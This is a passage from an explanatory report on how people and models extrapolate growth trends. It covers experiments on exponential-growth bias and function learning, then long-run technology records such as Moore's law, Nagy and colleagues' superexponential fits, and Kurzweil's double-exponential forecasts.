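The students did worst on the question about slowing the disease, where 94 per cent of one group and 87 per cent of the other answered too low. Their bias on the other two questions does not fully explain this. The correct answer is the difference between the correct answers to those two questions, so a consistent student's answer should equal the difference between his or her own answers to them. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reports that among students who saw this question first, 66 per cent of the growth-rate group and 76 per cent of the doubling-time group gave a smaller number than their other answers implied. People seem to have particular trouble seeing how much a change in the growth rate matters.

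The students received a fixed fee, so they had no financial reason to take care. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about the relative value of financial assets. The participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends for help, but about a third still ignored compounding entirely, and 96 per cent underestimated it to some degree. Neither age nor education predicted the size of the error. When the question involved regular payments into an account, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments, even before interest.

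### Models of the bias

In Schonger and Sele's notation, Wagenaar and Sagaria's model is

b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

where b(t) is what a person believes the quantity will be at time t, κ is its starting value and ρ is its growth rate per period. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the exponent, while α, which is at least 1, raises every answer by the same factor and so partly makes up for the shrinking. Someone without the bias has α = β = 1.

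Levy and Tasoff use α differently, for how accurately a person perceives compounding. With a constant growth rate, their model is

b(t) = κ[(1 + αρ)^t + (1 − α)ρt]

People estimate growth as if a fraction α of each period's interest compounds and the rest earns no further interest. A person with α = 1 sees the exponential correctly, and a person with α = 0 expects a straight line. The median estimate of α in the sample was 0.6.

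Schonger and Sele describe Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of the true exponential and a straight line, ακ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α)κ(1 + ρt). The two formulas agree when α is 0 or 1 but can differ greatly in between. The table shows what each one implies for a quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year, with the bias parameter set to 0.6 throughout. It leaves out Wagenaar and Sagaria's upward correction.

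| | True value | Wagenaar and Sagaria | Levy and Tasoff | Weighted average | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| After 10 years | 2.59 | 1.77 | 2.19 | 2.36 | 2 |
| After 30 years | 17.4 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 4 |
| After 60 years | 304 | 31 | 35 | 185 | 7 |
| Years to grow 100-fold | 48 | 81 | 78 | 53 | 990 |

The first row shows one of Levy and Tasoff's objections to the older model, which predicts that people underestimate growth from the first year. Nothing has compounded after one year, so people have no compounding to neglect, and three quarters of their sample answered such questions exactly right. The older model also has no setting that describes the third of the sample who expected a straight line.

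The last row matters most for forecasting dates. Under the weighted average, a person expects any distant milestone about five years later than it will arrive. Under Levy and Tasoff's model, the error grows with distance, because the person in effect extrapolates at 6 per cent instead of 10 and so expects every distant milestone to take roughly 60 per cent longer than it will.

Levy and Tasoff's model also covers growth rates that vary or are negative. An investment that gains 10 per cent and then loses 10 per cent ends up 1 per cent down, but someone who ignores compounding expects to break even. An asset that loses 10 per cent of its value every year is still worth about 35 per cent of its original value after ten years, but the same person expects it to be worth nothing. Levy and Tasoff's participants undervalued depreciating assets, as the model predicts.

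The Swiss results are hard to explain with any model that has a single fixed parameter. The median answers for fast growth correspond to a β of about 0.39 among students who knew the growth rate and 0.80 among those who knew the doubling time. In Levy and Tasoff's model, the corresponding values of α are about 0.31 and 0.74. Their model allows for some effect of wording because it treats the stated period as the unit in which people compound, so longer periods mean fewer steps at which to make an error. But if α stayed at 0.31, changing from days to doublings would raise the median answer only from 15,000 to about 21,000, far below the 256,000 given by students who knew the doubling time. People seem to do a different calculation when they are given a doubling time, and they are better at it.

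### Whether people know their errors

Schonger and Sele also asked their students how they thought most of the others had done on the fast-growth question. In the growth-rate group, 83 per cent expected the others to answer too low, as did 91 per cent of the doubling-time group. Most of these students had just made the same mistake, so being aware of the bias in other people evidently did not protect them from it.

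For *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) had business students answer 14 questions about savings and investments, first without a calculator and then with one. After each answer, the students estimated the chance that it was within 10 per cent of the correct answer. In the first round, they also said how much of a possible 15 euros in winnings they would give up to have their later, calculator-aided answer count instead. Under the payment rules, they could lose money by misstating either number.

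The two rounds separate trouble with arithmetic, which a calculator solves, from trouble with the concept. The questions ranged from the future value of a single investment, for which the students knew the formula, to the value of a savings plan with yearly contributions, for which most would not know it.

The students greatly overestimated their accuracy. On average they were also willing to pay too much for the calculator, though the researchers had predicted that overconfident people would undervalue it. Their offers had little to do with how much it helped. They offered more when a question felt difficult, but a calculator was likely to help least on the hardest questions. The students apparently did not know whether they were struggling with the arithmetic or the concept. Forecasters may similarly feel that they are solving the problem when they are only working more carefully with the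 wrong formula.

Warnings have had mixed results. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases for each day from 17 to 23 March 2020. Some of them first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. Reading this mainly made their sequence of guesses curve more, rather than rise more steeply overall. But the text also included the fact that cases were doubling every three days. Given the Swiss results, the doubling time may well have caused the improvement instead of the warning.

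Breaking a long forecast into intermediate steps has also reduced the bias in some experiments. Levy and Tasoff found that a short lesson with graphs had no effect.

### Reading growth off a graph

A forecaster working from a chart has to infer the growth rate and the type of curve at the same time. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on this task in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. They varied the type of curve (linear or exponential), the amount of noise, the scale of the vertical axis (linear or logarithmic), and how people answered (by pointing to a position or naming a number).

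People extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponentials. They did so whether they answered by pointing or with a number, so the error did not come only from converting what they saw into a number. They underestimated less when they knew more mathematics, when the axis was logarithmic, and when the researchers showed a clean exponential curve instead of scattered points.

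The researchers could explain these results with a model in which people read the data almost optimally but sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, one that grows with the square of time. If an exponential has the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the best-fitting quadratic is never more than 0.7 away from any of them, so even modest noise would hide the difference. The quadratic then gives 25 instead of 32 one step after the last point, and 67 instead of 256 four steps after it. Someone who made this mistake would see that growth was speeding up but would still forecast only about a quarter of the true value four steps ahead.

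Keren and Jones had earlier disputed much the same question. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended Wagenaar's view that people recognise an exponential but misjudge its parameters. Jones argued that they extend a polynomial, such as a quadratic. The graph experiments support Jones, but only for some answers, since people make this mistake only occasionally in the model of Ciccione and colleagues. Neither view fits the people in the financial experiments who knew the growth rate but failed to compound it.

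A logarithmic axis helps because it turns an exponential into a straight line, which people extend well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each made forecasts from 20 epidemic charts. On ordinary axes, their forecasts fell furthest below the target when the epidemic was more advanced, but on logarithmic axes their forecasts were near the target.

Other researchers had found the opposite, that logarithmic axes confuse people, and that even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately on ordinary ones. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the better axis depends on the task. They showed 95 students in Lithuania invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a logarithmic or an ordinary axis, and asked them to describe the chart and forecast from it. One question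 was about a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis this point represents about 300, but someone who reads the axis as an ordinary one will answer about 500.

Students with the ordinary axis answered about 90 per cent of the descriptive questions correctly. Those with the logarithmic axis made more mistakes, often because they misread the marks between the labels. In forecasting, the students with the ordinary axis did worse. The Czech outbreak was following Spain's course with a delay, but on the ordinary axis it still looked more like Finland's smaller outbreak, and about 40 per cent of the students who saw that chart chose the wrong country. *Is my visualization better than yours?* also reports that, when asked for the number of Czech cases a few days ahead, students answered too low from the ordinary axis and too high from the logarithmic one.

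A short lesson reduced the errors on both axes. Computer science students had done no better than language students before the lesson, but they gained more from it. This may help explain why findings on the effect of mathematical knowledge conflict. Such knowledge may do little to improve people's first impressions but help them more once they have been told what to look for.

### Flattening a trend as a sensible habit

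All these experiments count a low answer as an error because the experimenter has decided that growth continues at the same rate, which real growth seldom does. Forecasting researchers have long known that people tend to forecast rising trends too low and falling trends too high, a habit called trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013) defended the habit on the grounds that many exponential trends in the real world are the early part of a logistic curve, so a person who expects growth to slow has learned how real trends often behave.

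Britain's covid-19 cases illustrate this. Had they kept doubling as fast as they did up to 23 March 2020, the confirmed count would have reached about 24 million after another 30 days, more than a third of the population. A student that month who doubted that cases would grow unchecked for 30 days was making a reasonable judgement about epidemics, even if it was the wrong answer to a question that specified such growth.

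In the graph experiments, people flattened noisy exponentials more than clean ones. This also fits the defence, because it makes sense to rely more on what usually happens when the data are unclear. A steady rise does not require the ever larger increases that a real limit would soon prevent, so people's accuracy with straight lines counts against the defence less than it may seem to.

But expecting growth to slow cannot explain why the wording of the question changes people's answers. A student who expects an epidemic to level off should expect this whether the question gives a growth rate or a doubling time, yet the median answers differed by a factor of 17. The choice of axis should not matter either, since both graphs show the same epidemic.

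It is also hard to see why anyone would damp a trend when money earns a stated rate of interest for a stated number of years. Depreciating assets provide a sharper test because the two explanations make opposite predictions. People who damp trends should overestimate a falling value because they expect it to level off too soon, while people who neglect compounding should underestimate it because they subtract the same amount every year. Levy and Tasoff's participants underestimated it, as neglect of compounding predicts.

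Low forecasts therefore seem to have two causes. When people know the growth rate and have to work out the result, they fail to compound. When they extend a series from data, they may also be drawing on experience of growth that levelled off, though the experiments on graphs do not cleanly separate this from misreading the curve. Failing to compound is always a mistake, but expecting growth to level off is a prior (a belief held before looking at the data), and how good it is depends on how close the ceiling is. People who damp a trend while growth is still far below its ceiling will forecast too low, as Sandberg and colleagues' early S-curve fits did.

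### Growth faster than exponential

Ciccione and colleagues showed people only straight lines and exponentials, and Schonger and Sele used only constant growth rates, so their results do not directly show how people extend a double exponential. Levy and Tasoff's model can predict this because it allows the growth rate to change between periods. For the exponential that doubles every year, a person with the median α of 0.6 expects 12.5 after five years instead of 32, or 39 per cent of the true value. For the double exponential in the report's opening table, the same person expects 44 instead of 174, or 25 per cent. This assumes that the person already knows the growth rate for each of the five years, which no forecaster does.

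Logarithmic axes would probably help less here than with exponentials. Someone who sees the double exponential's first three yearly values on such an axis and extends the last segment in a straight line will forecast 56 for year five, about a third of the true value. For year ten they will forecast about 3,600, when the true value is about 65 million. If the growth is logistic, the same method gives too high a forecast. Extending a line on a logarithmic axis corrects the bias only when the doubling time is constant.

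## Experiments on how people infer a rule from examples

Anyone who extends a curve beyond the data assumes that some rule still holds there, even if they could not state it. Psychologists study how people form such rules in function-learning experiments, where participants infer how two quantities are related from examples. Most participants lean towards straight lines when the examples fit more than one rule, although a few follow a curve closely.

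### Why the test lies outside the examples

Suppose a gardener has seen 40 grams of fertiliser produce a plant 80 centimetres tall, and 50 grams produce one 100 centimetres tall. She can estimate the height for 45 grams by choosing a value between the two she remembers. For 90 grams, the most similar case she remembers is still the 100-centimetre plant, so she needs a rule to give any other answer. Good answers inside the observed range are therefore only weak evidence that a person has found a rule.

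In *Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”*, Schulz (2019) traces the first such experiments to J. D. Carroll. In 1963, Carroll used extrapolation to challenge the idea that people simply respond to something new as they did to the most similar thing they had met before.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested this more thoroughly by asking 108 students to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects arousal. On each of 200 trials, a student saw a bar showing the amount, set a second bar to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct answer. The scale for the amount ran from 0 to 100, but the training amounts all lay between 30 and 70. The students then answered 45 questions without feedback, 15 each for amounts below, inside and above the training range.

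Each student learned a straight line, a quadratic curve that peaked at 50, or a curve that the researchers call exponential. That curve levels off towards 200, so the experiment does not show how people extend exponential growth.

The students' answers to new questions inside the training range were off by an average of 3.2 on a scale of 250, only slightly worse than the 2.4 they had reached by the end of training. On questions outside that range, they gave answers far beyond any they had seen, usually in the right direction, but their errors were larger and more systematic.

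These errors were large for the quadratic curve. The correct answer never fell below 177 in training, but it was about 10 for amounts of 1 and 99. The students who extrapolated at both ends gave average answers of 63 and 81 for those amounts. Continuing the curve's slope in a straight line from either edge of the training range would give 80.

The students' answers were also too high on the curve that levels off. Both curves bend downwards, so a straight line drawn from the edge of the training range lies above them. Exponential growth bends upwards, so the same straight-line extrapolation would produce forecasts that are too low, as in the experiments on exponential growth bias.

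The results for the straight line are harder to explain, because the students answered too low at both ends. At the top, the correct answer came within 3 units of the end of the response bar, which left little room to answer too high. But this can't explain the low answers at the bottom.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 24 students only to memorise pairs of hormone doses and plant heights, without mentioning any relation between them. The students extended the quadratic in nearly the same way, so people seem to pick up a relation even when nobody asks them to look for one.

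### Remembered examples joined to a straight line

DeLosh and colleagues compared the students' answers with several models. A model that relied only on remembered examples barely went beyond the answers it had learned. A model that fitted polynomials continued the line and the quadratic perfectly, making none of the students' errors. Because neither model matched the students' answers, the researchers proposed a hybrid, the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM.

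EXAM first learns to associate each training input with its output. When it receives a new input X, it finds a similar training input, Xᵢ, and retrieves the output for it and for its neighbours on either side. It works out the slope between the neighbours and follows that slope from Xᵢ to X:

answer = Y(Xᵢ) + (X − Xᵢ) × [Y(Xᵢ₊₁) − Y(Xᵢ₋₁)] / (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁)

At the edge of the training range, Xᵢ has only one neighbour, so EXAM uses Xᵢ itself in place of the missing one. Some of the students who learned the quadratic trained on only eight amounts. The lowest two were 30.5, with an output of 178, and 36, with an output of 194, so the slope between them is 16/5.5, or about 2.9. For an amount of 1, a version of EXAM with perfect memory starts from 178 and subtracts 2.9 for each of the 29.5 units between 30.5 and 1, which gives 92. The correct answer is 10, and copying the output of the nearest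 remembered example would give 178.

EXAM matched the students' average answers better than the other models did, including the students' overestimates on both curves. It was weaker on the straight line, because with the same settings for all three relations it extended the line correctly, while the students' answers fell short of it. EXAM reproduced the shortfall only with settings that made it learn the examples at the edges of the range poorly, and even then it fitted the lower end less well.

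*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) points out two further limits of EXAM. People can sometimes learn to extrapolate along a curve, but EXAM extrapolates only in straight lines. People can also hold two rules at once. In a 2004 experiment by Michael Kalish, Stephan Lewandowsky and John Kruschke, people trained on two parallel line segments with a gap between them. Many of their answers in the gap lay on one line or the other, whereas EXAM would give a single answer for each input.

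### The drift towards a straight line

If people favour straight lines before seeing any examples, this preference should show most clearly when the examples are weak. Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Lewandowsky used this idea in a 2007 experiment. The first student learned from 50 pairs of bar lengths and then predicted the second length for 50 inputs. The next student trained on those predictions, and so on for nine students. None knew that their answers would train someone else.

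The researchers ran 32 of these chains with 288 students. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. After nine students, 28 chains had arrived at a rising line, including chains that began with random pairs. Three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled.

The researchers read this as evidence of a prior because of a result about learners who follow Bayes's rule. Such a learner gives each rule h a probability in proportion to its prior probability, p(h), multiplied by how well it predicts the data d. If the learner then picks a rule at random according to these probabilities, p(h|d), and generates data from it for the next learner, the prior is the one distribution that the chain leaves unchanged:

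Σ p(h|d) × p(d) = p(h)

The sum is over all possible data, each weighted by its probability under the prior. Under fairly general conditions, the chain approaches this distribution wherever it starts.

Suppose every learner initially considers a line four times as likely as a U-shape, and one time in ten, data from either rule look as if they came from the other. If the first learner's data look U-shaped, that learner has a 69 per cent chance of picking the U-shape. The chance falls to 46 per cent for the second learner, 34 per cent for the third and 20 per cent for the ninth, equal to each learner's initial probability for the U-shape.

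Real students may not choose rules in this way. If every learner in the example picked whichever rule was more probable, the chain would end with lines and U-shapes equally common, despite the prior of four to one. Mistakes in reading or setting the bars could also affect where a chain ends up. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people favour rising lines than of how strongly they favour them. Studies of learning speed support the same preference, because people usually learn rising lines most easily, then falling lines, and have more trouble with curves that change direction.

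### Two learners, one series

A prior can determine a forecast when the data barely distinguish the candidate rules. Suppose a bricklayer and a bacteriologist see the same five yearly readings, each with a typical error of 1. Both consider only two rules, the line 9.6 + 2.7t and the exponential 10 × 1.2^t, where t is the year. The bricklayer is used to steady output and starts 90 per cent sure of the line, while the bacteriologist is used to cultures that multiply and starts equally sure of the exponential.

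| Year | Reading | Line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12.3 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 17 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 21 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| 10 | – | 36.6 | 61.9 |
| 20 | – | 63.6 | 383 |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the readings are only 1.3 times as probable under the exponential as under the line. After seeing them, the bricklayer is still 87 per cent sure of the line, and the bacteriologist is 92 per cent sure of the exponential. Both have reasoned correctly, but their preferred forecasts for year 20 differ by a factor of six.

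If the next two readings fell exactly on the exponential, at 24.9 and 29.9, even the bricklayer would consider that curve more than a thousand times as likely as the line. The odds change this fast because both curves are fixed. A bricklayer who could tilt the line to fit the new readings would keep favoring it for longer.

### Rules and similarity in one model

Lucas and colleagues describe people's expectations about curves with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its central part is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs, x and x′, should vary together. One common kernel is

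K(x, x′) = a² × exp(−(x − x′)²/b²)

where a sets the size of the variation and b the distance over which it fades. Nearby inputs should have similar outputs, while distant ones tell the learner almost nothing about each other. This is learning from similar examples, and far from the data its predictions return to whatever average the learner expected at the start.

A rule can also be written as a kernel. If c and m in the line y = c + mx are independent, each with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the outputs at x and x′ have a covariance of 1 + xx′. This covariance does not fade with distance, so the examples inform predictions however far away they are. Lucas and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that learning rules and relying on similarity are two views of the same solution. People can still differ in which kernel they use, and so in how they extrapolate.

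Their model mixes four kinds of relation: rising lines (prior weight 8), falling lines (1), quadratics (0.1) and other smooth curves (0.01). A rising line therefore starts with a probability of about 88 per cent. The researchers chose these weights to reflect how easily people learn each kind and did not tune them to the results they were testing.

On the quadratic from the 1997 experiment, the model's extrapolations had a correlation of only 0.51 with the students' average answers. An extended version, which allows several relations to hold at once, reached 0.96. EXAM did equally well, but with settings chosen separately for each relation. A high correlation doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, since forecasts that are always double the true values can still correlate perfectly with them. This may be why Lucas and colleagues describe people's extension of the straight line as nearly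 optimal, although DeLosh and colleagues considered the low answers important evidence against a simple rule.

The extended model also drifts towards a rising line when it learns from its own answers, but more slowly than the students did. Lucas and colleagues suggest that people may have a stronger preference for rising lines than the one built into the model, or may treat some points as anomalies. They based the weights on earlier findings about what people learn easily, so the model shows that such a prior can explain the results, but it does not measure the prior independently.

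### Building a curve from parts

Airline passenger numbers rise over the years and also peak every summer, so four kinds of relation are too few to describe such a series. *Compositional inductive biases in function learning* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people break such patterns into simpler parts. Adding a linear kernel to a periodic one describes a trend with a repeating cycle, while multiplying them describes a cycle whose swings get larger.

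The same researchers had reported several of the experiments a year earlier in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*. They showed 52 people the beginnings of 20 curves and asked them to choose the best of three continuations for each. People chose the compositional continuation, the one built from simple parts, 69 per cent of the time. The true curves were also built from simple parts, so people might only have been recognising the correct answer. But when 65 others saw curves from a flexible model without such parts, they still chose the compositional continuation 68 per cent of the time.

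In another experiment, 36 people drew the missing parts of curves. In gaps within the data, the compositional model and the plain similarity kernel predicted the drawings about equally well, with typical errors of 58 and 56 units. Beyond the data, the compositional model did better, with a typical error of 84 units against 98. As in the 1997 experiment, the difference appeared mainly outside the observed range.

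These experiments show that people can prefer straight lines and still see structure in a complicated series. They cannot show whether people treat exponential growth as a simple building block, because the building blocks used were linear, periodic and smoothly varying functions, and none was specifically exponential.

### People who find a rule and people who rely on examples

Average answers can hide large differences between learners. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic in the first 1997 experiment, 29 extrapolated at both ends of the training range, and some of them followed the true curve almost exactly. Five extrapolated only at the low end. Two did not extrapolate and repeated outputs from training, as a person relying only on examples would. These differences did not appear during training or on new questions inside the training range.

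DeLosh and colleagues suggest that EXAM could account for such differences if some people used its straight-line step more often than others. This would explain why some students stayed close to the trained answers, but not why others followed the quadratic.

People may also discover a rule suddenly instead of improving gradually. Roderick Seow, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reports preliminary evidence of such jumps in some learners. This evidence fits an older theory by Berndt Brehmer, in which people first search for a suitable type of rule and then learn its parameters. Average performance could then improve smoothly even if each person changed their mind abruptly, because they did so at different times.

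Extrapolation tests are also an imperfect way to tell who has learned the rule. A person may know that a curve turns down and still misjudge how steeply it falls. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) claims more broadly that accuracy on these tests understates how much people have learned about the rule.

### What experts bring to a forecast

The students in these experiments had little reason to prefer one curve over another, because the scenarios they were given, about an unknown substance or a plant hormone, gave almost no information about the curve's shape. An epidemiologist, by contrast, knows that an outbreak runs out of people to infect, and an engineer may know which physical limit a device is approaching.

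Even modest background knowledge can change how people extrapolate. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* (Byun, 1995) found that people tended to rely on their prior beliefs when extrapolating beyond the examples, even after learning the relation in those examples very well. An expert might therefore avoid the habit of extrapolating in a straight line, or might hold on to a mistaken theory despite fitting all the past data.

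The laboratory tasks also differ from forecasting. The 1997 students saw inputs in random order and corrected themselves after every answer, while a forecaster sees a series in chronological order and may wait years for feedback. The students' response bar ended at 250, too low for growth that doubles many times. Experts can also change the axis, look up similar cases or fit several curves before they answer. The preference for straight lines is therefore best established for people with a few examples and no theory, and it may be much weaker in specialists who have a reason to expect a particular curve.

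## What long records of technology show

In 1965 Gordon Moore extended a line through a few early points and got the next decade about right. According to EEJournal, his chart had five points, all component counts from actual devices, on a base-2 logarithmic axis where each step up is one doubling. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put the growth at roughly a factor of two per year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He therefore projected 65,000 components per circuit by 1975, which is 2 to the power of 16, rounded, or one doubling a year from the first planar transistor in 1959.

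Moore counted the components in the circuit with the lowest cost per component, not in the largest circuit that anyone could build. In 1965, the lowest-cost circuit had about 50. Smaller circuits spread the cost of the silicon and the package over fewer components, and larger ones were faulty too often. His cost curves suggested about 1,000 components by 1970, whereas his other method, doubling the count every year from 50, gives 1,600.

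Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had indeed doubled about every year. By then he was plotting the most complex circuits on sale instead of the cheapest per component. He attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger chips, a factor of about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

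Moore expected the first two causes to continue. He thought the third could contribute at most another factor of four, because components already covered most of the chip's surface. Without it, the other two would have produced about nine doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

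Doubling every year from 1975 would have given about 67 million components per chip by 1985. Doubling every two years gives about 2 million, and Moore wrote of several million. The one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s had about 2 million, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. All of Moore's data up to 1975 fitted yearly doubling, so he could not have found the slowdown by fitting a curve to them.

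Sources disagree on whether the two-year doubling still holds. In 2023 Our World in Data wrote that it had held for more than 50 years. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports that Moore's law is definitely slowing. He bases this on transistor counts for computer processors from 1975 to 2025, taken from a new database that his firm built with colleagues at MIT. According to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report on the chip industry's roadmap, logic circuit density grew by about 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 1.7 years, and has grown markedly more slowly since.

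A slowdown of this kind is easy to miss on a long chart. Suppose a count doubles every two years for 40 years, then every three years for the next ten. It ends at less than a third of the value the original trend would have given, but on a logarithmic chart of all 50 years, the shortfall is only 7 per cent of the chart's height.

Moore's law may also be a poor guide to other technologies, because chip makers adopted it as a target. Mollick (2006) describes how the industry based production goals on the law's predictions, and how those goals reinforced the law. However, he finds that the law's reputation does not match its actual performance.

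### Six series and four curves

Moore's points covered only a few years. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) looked for a bend in much longer records, which Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected. Three of the six series measure storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, and calculations per second. The other three measure storage, bandwidth and calculation speed per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computing data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

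Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and concluded that growth was roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues used the same data but a more flexible family of curves:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. These curves solve the power rule dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 − λ, so λ = 0 gives an exponential and negative values give hyperbolas. Testing for exponential growth therefore means checking whether the estimate of λ differs from zero.

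In this family, the doubling time changes by a fixed amount each year. When λ is −0.1, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.07 years each year, so a technology that currently doubles every two years would reach the vertical asymptote in about 30 years.

The researchers also dropped the assumption of independent errors, which the data contradicted. In their model, the correlation between the errors of two readings is exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), where |t − t′| is the number of years between the readings and ρ sets how slowly the correlation fades as that gap grows.

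The estimate of λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so the exponential was rejected each time. But the standard errors on the calculated dates of the vertical asymptotes were too large for the dates to be meaningful.

They then also fitted a double exponential and a curve made of two exponentials joined at a break, with the date of the break calculated by computer. They preferred to compare the curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is similar to the AIC but has a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter, where n is the number of readings. With 20 readings the penalty is 3.0, compared with 2 for the AIC.

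| Curve | Fitted parameters, including two for the errors | Result in the six series |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Better BIC than the double exponential in four |
| Double exponential | 5 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in two |
| Two joined exponentials | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five |

Nagy and colleagues considered these differences much too small to rank the three faster curves. The curves lie close together within the data but diverge widely when extrapolated over the following decades. The test that favoured two joined exponentials over one also probably rejects the single exponential too easily. If there was no break, the break date has no meaning, so the usual significance levels for an extra parameter do not apply. The rejection based on λ does not have this problem.

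Detecting the bend took long records because the growth rate rose slowly. In Kurzweil's fit for computing, the doubling time in 1950 is roughly 2.2 years and the growth rate rises by about 1.2 per cent a year. With those values, ten evenly spaced readings and independent errors of σ = 0.5, a record must span about 38 years to have even odds of showing the bend. Persistent errors would generally make the wait longer. An engineer in 1960 with a decade of data had almost no chance of detecting it.

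Nagy and colleagues left a 2001 AlphaServer out of the computing data after Magee confirmed that the published figures for it were wrong. It was one of the last machines in the data, where a mistake distorts the estimated bend most.

The 2011 result from Nagy and colleagues fits the past century better than the years since. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that magnetic storage density is now growing very slowly and that growth in optical fibre capacity is flattening. The 2011 study covered both kinds of technology. Anyone who accepted its evidence for hyperbolic or double-exponential growth would have expected these doubling times to keep shrinking. Nagy and colleagues had warned that the trends might not last.

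### Kurzweil, Tuomi and a century of computing

Ray Kurzweil had made a bolder claim about computing. He argued that its price-performance, measured in calculations per second for $1,000, had followed a double exponential throughout the twentieth century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the doubling time at three years early in the century, two years in the middle and one year at the time of writing. He also derives the curve from feedback between knowledge and computing power. His fit to the data is

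S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. The growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or by about 1.2 per cent a year. The doubling time in this formula is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, challenged the evidence for such claims. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he showed how people had stretched the law from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. He concluded that its common versions had not held in the preceding decades. One popular version has performance doubling every 18 months, which gives a 10,000-fold increase in 20 years, while doubling every two years gives a 1,000-fold one. In a 2003 essay on Kurzweil, Tuomi disputed that the historical data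 showed accelerating growth at all.

Kurzweil replied that Moore's law covers only the latest of several computing technologies, so trouble with transistor counts does not refute a trend that began with mechanical calculators. This fairly answers an argument about chips alone. He was less convincing when he treated Moore's 1975 revision as the correction of an old estimate. Moore wrote that complexity had doubled about every year until then, and he gave a reason to expect slower doubling soon. The doubling time of chip complexity therefore lengthened in the 1970s, while Kurzweil's broader measure was supposed to be speeding up.

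Random error is an unlikely explanation for Kurzweil's bend. His formula gives about 48 doublings in a century. With ten independent readings over that time, the usual test would detect the bend about half the time even if a typical reading were wrong by a factor of 15. Nagy and colleagues also found acceleration in data that Kurzweil had not collected. He seems to have been right that growth sped up over the long record. The evidence for a double exponential is much weaker, since that curve came third in Nagy and colleagues' close comparison.

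Kurzweil also used his formula to make forecasts, and the date of the first has now passed. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion calculations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. That is about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, roughly 1/200 of the forecast. In the 8-bit arithmetic that many AI systems use, the card performs up to about 660 trillion, which per $1,000 is still only about 1/25 of the forecast.

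Starting from the formula's value for 2000, the card implies an average doubling time of 1.6 years in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.3 years in 8-bit. The double exponential required the doubling time to fall from 1.2 years to about 0.9. Even a plain exponential with a fixed doubling time of 1.2 years would have predicted too high a value. One graphics card is a crude test, and a different machine or price would change the numbers, but the 8-bit figure is already generous to Kurzweil.

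### Joined technologies and chosen machines

On a logarithmic axis, a series that runs from mechanical calculators to microchips can bend upwards even if no single technology's growth rate increased. Suppose mechanical machines double in performance every ten years for 50 years, and electronic ones then double every two years for another 50. The first half of the record contains 5 doublings and the second half 25, so a single curve through the whole record has to bend upwards.

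A double exponential can pass exactly through the start, midpoint and end of this record. Extending that curve another 50 years gives 125 doublings, while electronic technology improving at its established pace would give 25. Both descriptions include the acceleration in the record, but in the second it happened only once.

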